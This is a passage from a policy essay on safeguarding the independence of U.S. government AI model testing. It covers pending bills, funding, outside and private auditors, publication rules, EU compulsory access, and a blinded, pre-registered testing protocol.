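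None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act 29–0, after adding work on standards for AI agents and on AI that does AI research. In August, Modern Action, a bill-tracking website, still listed that vote as the latest step. GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science* calls the center "newly authorized", but the trackers do not show a vote by the full House.

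The Senate bill had made less progress. In September, PolicyRisk's tracker page *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* listed it as introduced. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported that a 2024 version got through committee but did not make it into the annual defence bill, which lawmakers had hoped would carry it into law.

The Great American AI Act would also have put a three-year block on state laws about developing AI models. According to Transformer, that provision was too broad for most Democrats and "all but killed" the draft's chances in this Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

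Any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the coalition, Chamber of Progress, hopes consumer protection will get more attention when Democrats take over the majority.

#### What the bills would do for independence

Both House texts would make American leadership in AI one of the center's legal purposes. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Todd Young, also presents the Senate bill as a way to secure leadership in a "global race", although the bill's mission for the center does not mention it. Either House text would make it harder than it is today for a future director to drop the competitive work.

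The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the center some protection. The center's director could send findings directly to the National Security Council and would have a place in any White House process on AI policy. The director could also publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", so an official who wanted to stop a report would have to persuade the director or get the Commerce Secretary to dismiss them. Dismissal might not be difficult, because the director would have no fixed term.

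The consent rule could make the published record more lopsided, because American developers could block the center from publishing information about their unreleased models, while the center needs nobody's consent to report on an open-weight Chinese model. The bill directs the center to evaluate both American models and those of foreign adversaries, but the center might still publish mainly on the foreign ones, as CAISI has done since 2025.

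The same bill bars every level of government from using a company's information to regulate its related activities. This should make developers more willing to share information. But if testers found a serious danger in an unreleased model, officials who wanted to restrict the model might have to rely on other, possibly weaker evidence.

The center's limited funding is another weakness. Transformer explains that an attempt to raise its budget to $100 million failed because a House rule currently caps such bills at $20 million. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected $20 million to let the center do what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". IFP, a think tank, suggests other sources of money, including unspent Commerce Department funds and a new foundation to support NIST. If that foundation raised money from AI companies, it would need strict rules on donors.

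The Great American AI Act would let the center charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend the money without waiting for Congress. Fees would make it harder for politicians to underfund the center, but the center would then depend partly on the companies it tests. American drug makers have helped pay for the FDA's reviews since 1992 under arrangements that also set target times for decisions, so companies that pay fees can gain influence over an agency's pace.

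### Distance from the department that promotes AI

If the tester moved out of the Commerce Department, its superiors would no longer have a duty to increase sales of American AI. Carrigan found that agencies perform worse when they must both support and restrain the same companies, which favours such a move. But the move would not protect the tester from a president who wants faster releases. Even after Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, the official inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found traces of the old promotional attitude in the new regulator.

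Every American department has a stake in AI. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the departments of Energy, War or State. The Department of Energy has national security expertise, but its supercomputing agreement with AI companies makes it their partner. The Department of War buys AI, and in 2026 it was in a dispute with Anthropic. The State Department was preparing to press other countries to choose between American and Chinese coalitions.

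The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow the Commerce Secretary only to study moving the testing center, and only to another part of the department. The Great American AI Act would move the center out of NIST but keep it under the Secretary. That could make the center less independent, because NIST's scientists would no longer separate the testers from a Secretary who is responsible for trade.

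#### What separation would cost

Opponents of separation argue that a tester needs to be near other experts, the companies and political power. The center is housed at NIST alongside measurement scientists, and Transformer describes the center's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning OpenAI's models. Some of them might not move with the center to a new agency. GovCIO Media reported that Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that NIST already struggles to recruit AI experts. The ECB's experience with German banks also suggests that more distant supervisors can be less biased but less well informed.

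A small independent agency could also get less access to models. A developer may hand over a model partly because the Commerce Department can help it sell abroad or restrict its exports, and the agency would have neither power. UK AISI is the best evidence for keeping a tester close to government, since that closeness has not silenced it.

These objections are stronger against moving the center than against protecting it where it is. Giving the director a fixed term and adopting a rule on publication would not require any scientist to change jobs. Moving the center would be more useful if it gained the power to block a release, because its superiors would then have much more to gain from a favourable result.

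### Outside assessors

Another approach is to have someone outside the agency check its work. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed this for Executive Order 14409, under which the NSA's director both helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The paper objects that, under this arrangement, nobody outside the agency would have the expertise to catch errors.

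One proposal would give the job of testing to federally funded research and development centers, which are non-profit bodies that work for the government under long-term agreements. Its four candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by MITRE. The centers' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use. According to the proposal, the extra step would take time and resources, but this would be manageable because the centers already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

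This would protect assessments from commercial pressure better than from political pressure. The centers depend on the agencies that sponsor them, and the proposal lists the centers' existing relationships with the NSA and other agencies as an advantage. A laboratory that expects its next contract from the Department of War has some reason not to embarrass the department's partners.

An outside assessor can also have the same competitive mission. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends a federally funded laboratory for the Commerce Department. The laboratory would measure AI models and identify security risks, but it would also support "export promotion" and help keep American companies the trusted source of AI worldwide. Although its staff would not work for a company, a damaging finding about an American model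 would still conflict with part of their job.

The safeguard would be stronger if the assessor had a long contract that the agency could not cancel over a finding, and reported disagreements to Congress as well as to its sponsor. The safeguard would still leave out most of what the public wants to know, because the order's threshold covers only hacking ability.

### Licensed private auditors

The Great American AI Act would create a market of private auditors licensed by the center. It would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The computing threshold is easy to apply, but it could miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below it. Each developer would have to hire an auditor within a year and undergo an audit every six months. Auditors would examine how the company manages catastrophic risks,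 defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

This approach could attract more staff than government pay can, and the auditors would get deeper access than the center itself. Developers would have to provide records, systems and employees on request, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules. Auditors would have to report any important limits on what they saw. But Transformer points out that developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

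The obvious danger is that the developer chooses the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before its reform. The draft has no equivalent of Gujarat's random assignment or central payment of auditors. It requires auditors to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and it lets the center order a further audit to check earlier findings. But very few companies would be large enough to need an audit, and an auditor with three equally large clients would lose a third of its income if one left.

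The draft would also protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct. Qualified firms might refuse the work without some protection, but this much would leave a careless auditor with little to fear except losing its licence. The official who could revoke that licence would have a legal duty to ensure American leadership.

The goal of national leadership could affect even an honest audit because of how the draft defines acceptable risk. A developer has done enough if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the draft does not specify whose benefits count. An auditor who included the value of staying ahead of China could accept a higher risk from an American model than from an identical foreign one, just as the evaluator in the earlier example cleared a model after treating a false alarm as more harmful. Congress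 could prevent this by requiring auditors to state the risk separately from the benefits.

The auditing rules and the center would both expire after three years. The first audits could come as late as a year after the law passed, so there might be only four or five rounds from which to learn whether the system worked.

### Publication by default

At present, a test result is published only if someone decides to publish it. Publication could instead be the default, with the tester releasing its results on a set date unless a named official gave written reasons for withholding particular details. This would guard against selective publication, which can make domestic models look safer than they are. It would also make bias easier to detect, because outsiders could compare how the tester treats different companies. In figure skating, keeping judges' marks secret did not reduce favouritism.

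Testers would still need to remove attack methods, secret test questions and trade secrets before publishing. Results for an unreleased model could be held until its release, or longer if the developer was fixing a flaw. Testers could then publish a summary of what they examined, how long they had, and whether they found a serious weakness. If even a summary was too sensitive, a public list of completed tests would show that a result existed.

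The system would fail if most information were withheld as sensitive, which is likely if the interested party decides what is sensitive. The Senate bill comes close to letting companies decide, since its confidentiality rules cover whatever a company considers confidential. The Great American AI Act gives the decision to the center's director, but it exempts audit reports from freedom of information requests and provides the public with only periodic summaries of combined findings. A reader could learn that auditors had found weaknesses at some companies without learning which ones.

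The main drawback of requiring testers to publish their results is that developers may give them less time with a model or decline to take part. Testers may also avoid tests whose results would cause trouble. UK AISI's record suggests that regular publication need not drive developers away, but a rule that applied to every result would strain their goodwill more. Such a rule would work best if testers also had a legal right of access.

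### Compulsory access

A legal right to test would free testers from depending on a company's goodwill. The European Union's AI Act provides one for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to show whether the company has obeyed the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

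The AI Office can demand access to a model, including its source code, through its programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to test it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how well they work.

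Legal compulsion guarantees testers access to a model but not the company's help. A company threatened with a fine might supply only what the law demanded and contest the rest in court, instead of volunteering known weaknesses as Anthropic did. The EU's power also applies mainly to models offered in Europe, so it is less useful for testing a model months before release. A company can also keep its model out of the European market. Meta withheld one of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation.

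The EU also has a stake. Most of the leading models it could test are American or Chinese, so a harsh finding would rarely hurt a European company. American officials already regard some foreign rules as unfair burdens, and they could dismiss a European finding as self-interested, just as Chinese officials might dismiss an American one. Giving testers a right of access protects them from companies, but it doesn't prove that they treat all companies alike.

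### A nationality-neutral protocol

The safeguards above try to keep pressure away from testers. Another way is to organise the testing so that favouritism would be difficult to carry out or easy to see. A protocol for this could have five steps:

1. **Register the plan.** Before testing, the institute records which models it will compare, which tests and settings it will use, and what score would cause concern.
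2. **Test both sides alike.** Domestic and foreign models get the same number of attempts, the same tools and the same amount of preparation.
3. **Hide the developer's name.** The people who mark the answers and write the first draft of the conclusions see only "Model A" and "Model B".
4. **Have a partner repeat a sample.** An institute in another country chooses some of the tests and runs them again.
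5. **Publish both sets.** Results for domestic and foreign models appear together, with the partner's results beside them.

Registering a test plan in advance prevents an institute from choosing the tests or American models that give the most flattering results after seeing the scores. CAISI did part of this when it fixed its list of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro. An institute can register a secret plan by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document that reveals nothing about it but would change if anyone altered a word. New models sometimes make a plan unsuitable, so the institute should be able to amend it, provided it dates and explains each change.

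Registering one threshold for models from all countries matters as much as registering the tests. It would stop an evaluator from clearing a domestic model at 20% risk and flagging a foreign one at the same level. A government could still set the threshold too high, but outsiders could see the number and object to it.

It is fairer to put equal effort into testing each model, by spending the same number of hours adjusting each one on practice questions and then freezing the settings before the real test. Japan's first test of GLM-5.3 showed that "the same settings" cannot mean identical software options. Testers should also compare downloaded models with other downloaded models, and online services with other online services.

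#### Where blinding would fail

Hiding names matters when people judge whether an answer would help a criminal or how worrying a set of results is. The experiment with forensic experts suggests that knowing which side they are on can change people's judgements in such cases, even when the evidence is identical. Hiding names makes little difference when software checks whether a model has found a hidden file.

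Testers can often tell who made a model even when its name is hidden. A model may name its developer when it refuses a request, and some have a recognisable style. An answer that repeats Chinese government narratives probably came from a Chinese model, so blinding would be weakest in tests of political influence. If one model is far better than the others at hacking, an experienced tester will guess which it is from the score alone. Automatic marking does not entirely solve this, since a language model used as a marker may favour answers that resemble its own.

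People who attack a model's safeguards can't test it blind, because they need to know which protections they face and often talk to the developer. The institute can still separate them from the staff who judge their findings, and software can remove names and standard refusal phrases that might identify the model before those staff see the results.

The institute can also check whether blinding worked by asking markers to guess whether each answer came from a domestic or a foreign model. With 100 answers split evenly between the two, someone guessing at random would get about 50 right and have only a 3% chance of getting 60 or more. If markers score that high, the institute should report that they could probably tell the models apart.

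#### Repetition by a partner

A partner's check is useful only if the partner chooses which tests to repeat. Suppose an institute publishes 50 results and has skewed five of them. If the partner picks 10 at random, it has a 69% chance of including at least one skewed result, and if it picks 20, the chance is 93%. If the institute chose the sample, it could leave out all five.

An institute and the partner that checks its tests should agree beforehand on how large a difference in results requires an explanation, and share their full records when they find one that large. A difference alone would not prove bias, as the International Network's first joint exercise showed. The partner should also have a different stake from the institute it checks. Britain is a reasonable choice for checking American tests of Chinese models, but as an American ally it could share the same blind spot, and China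 might prefer Singapore.

The Senate bill would let only the company and the center see the company's confidential material, so a foreign partner could not see it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the center share information with institutes in friendly countries, but the company could still keep its information out of the public report. In that case the institute could publish the table with an empty row for its model, and readers would at least know which company had refused.

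Repeating 10 of 50 tests would add about a fifth to the cost of running them, and preparing each model with equal care would take more staff time. A center with a few dozen employees might test fewer models as a result. The protocol also doesn't cover risks that nobody chose to test. But two institutes could try it on models that are already public without a new law, beginning with American and Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.
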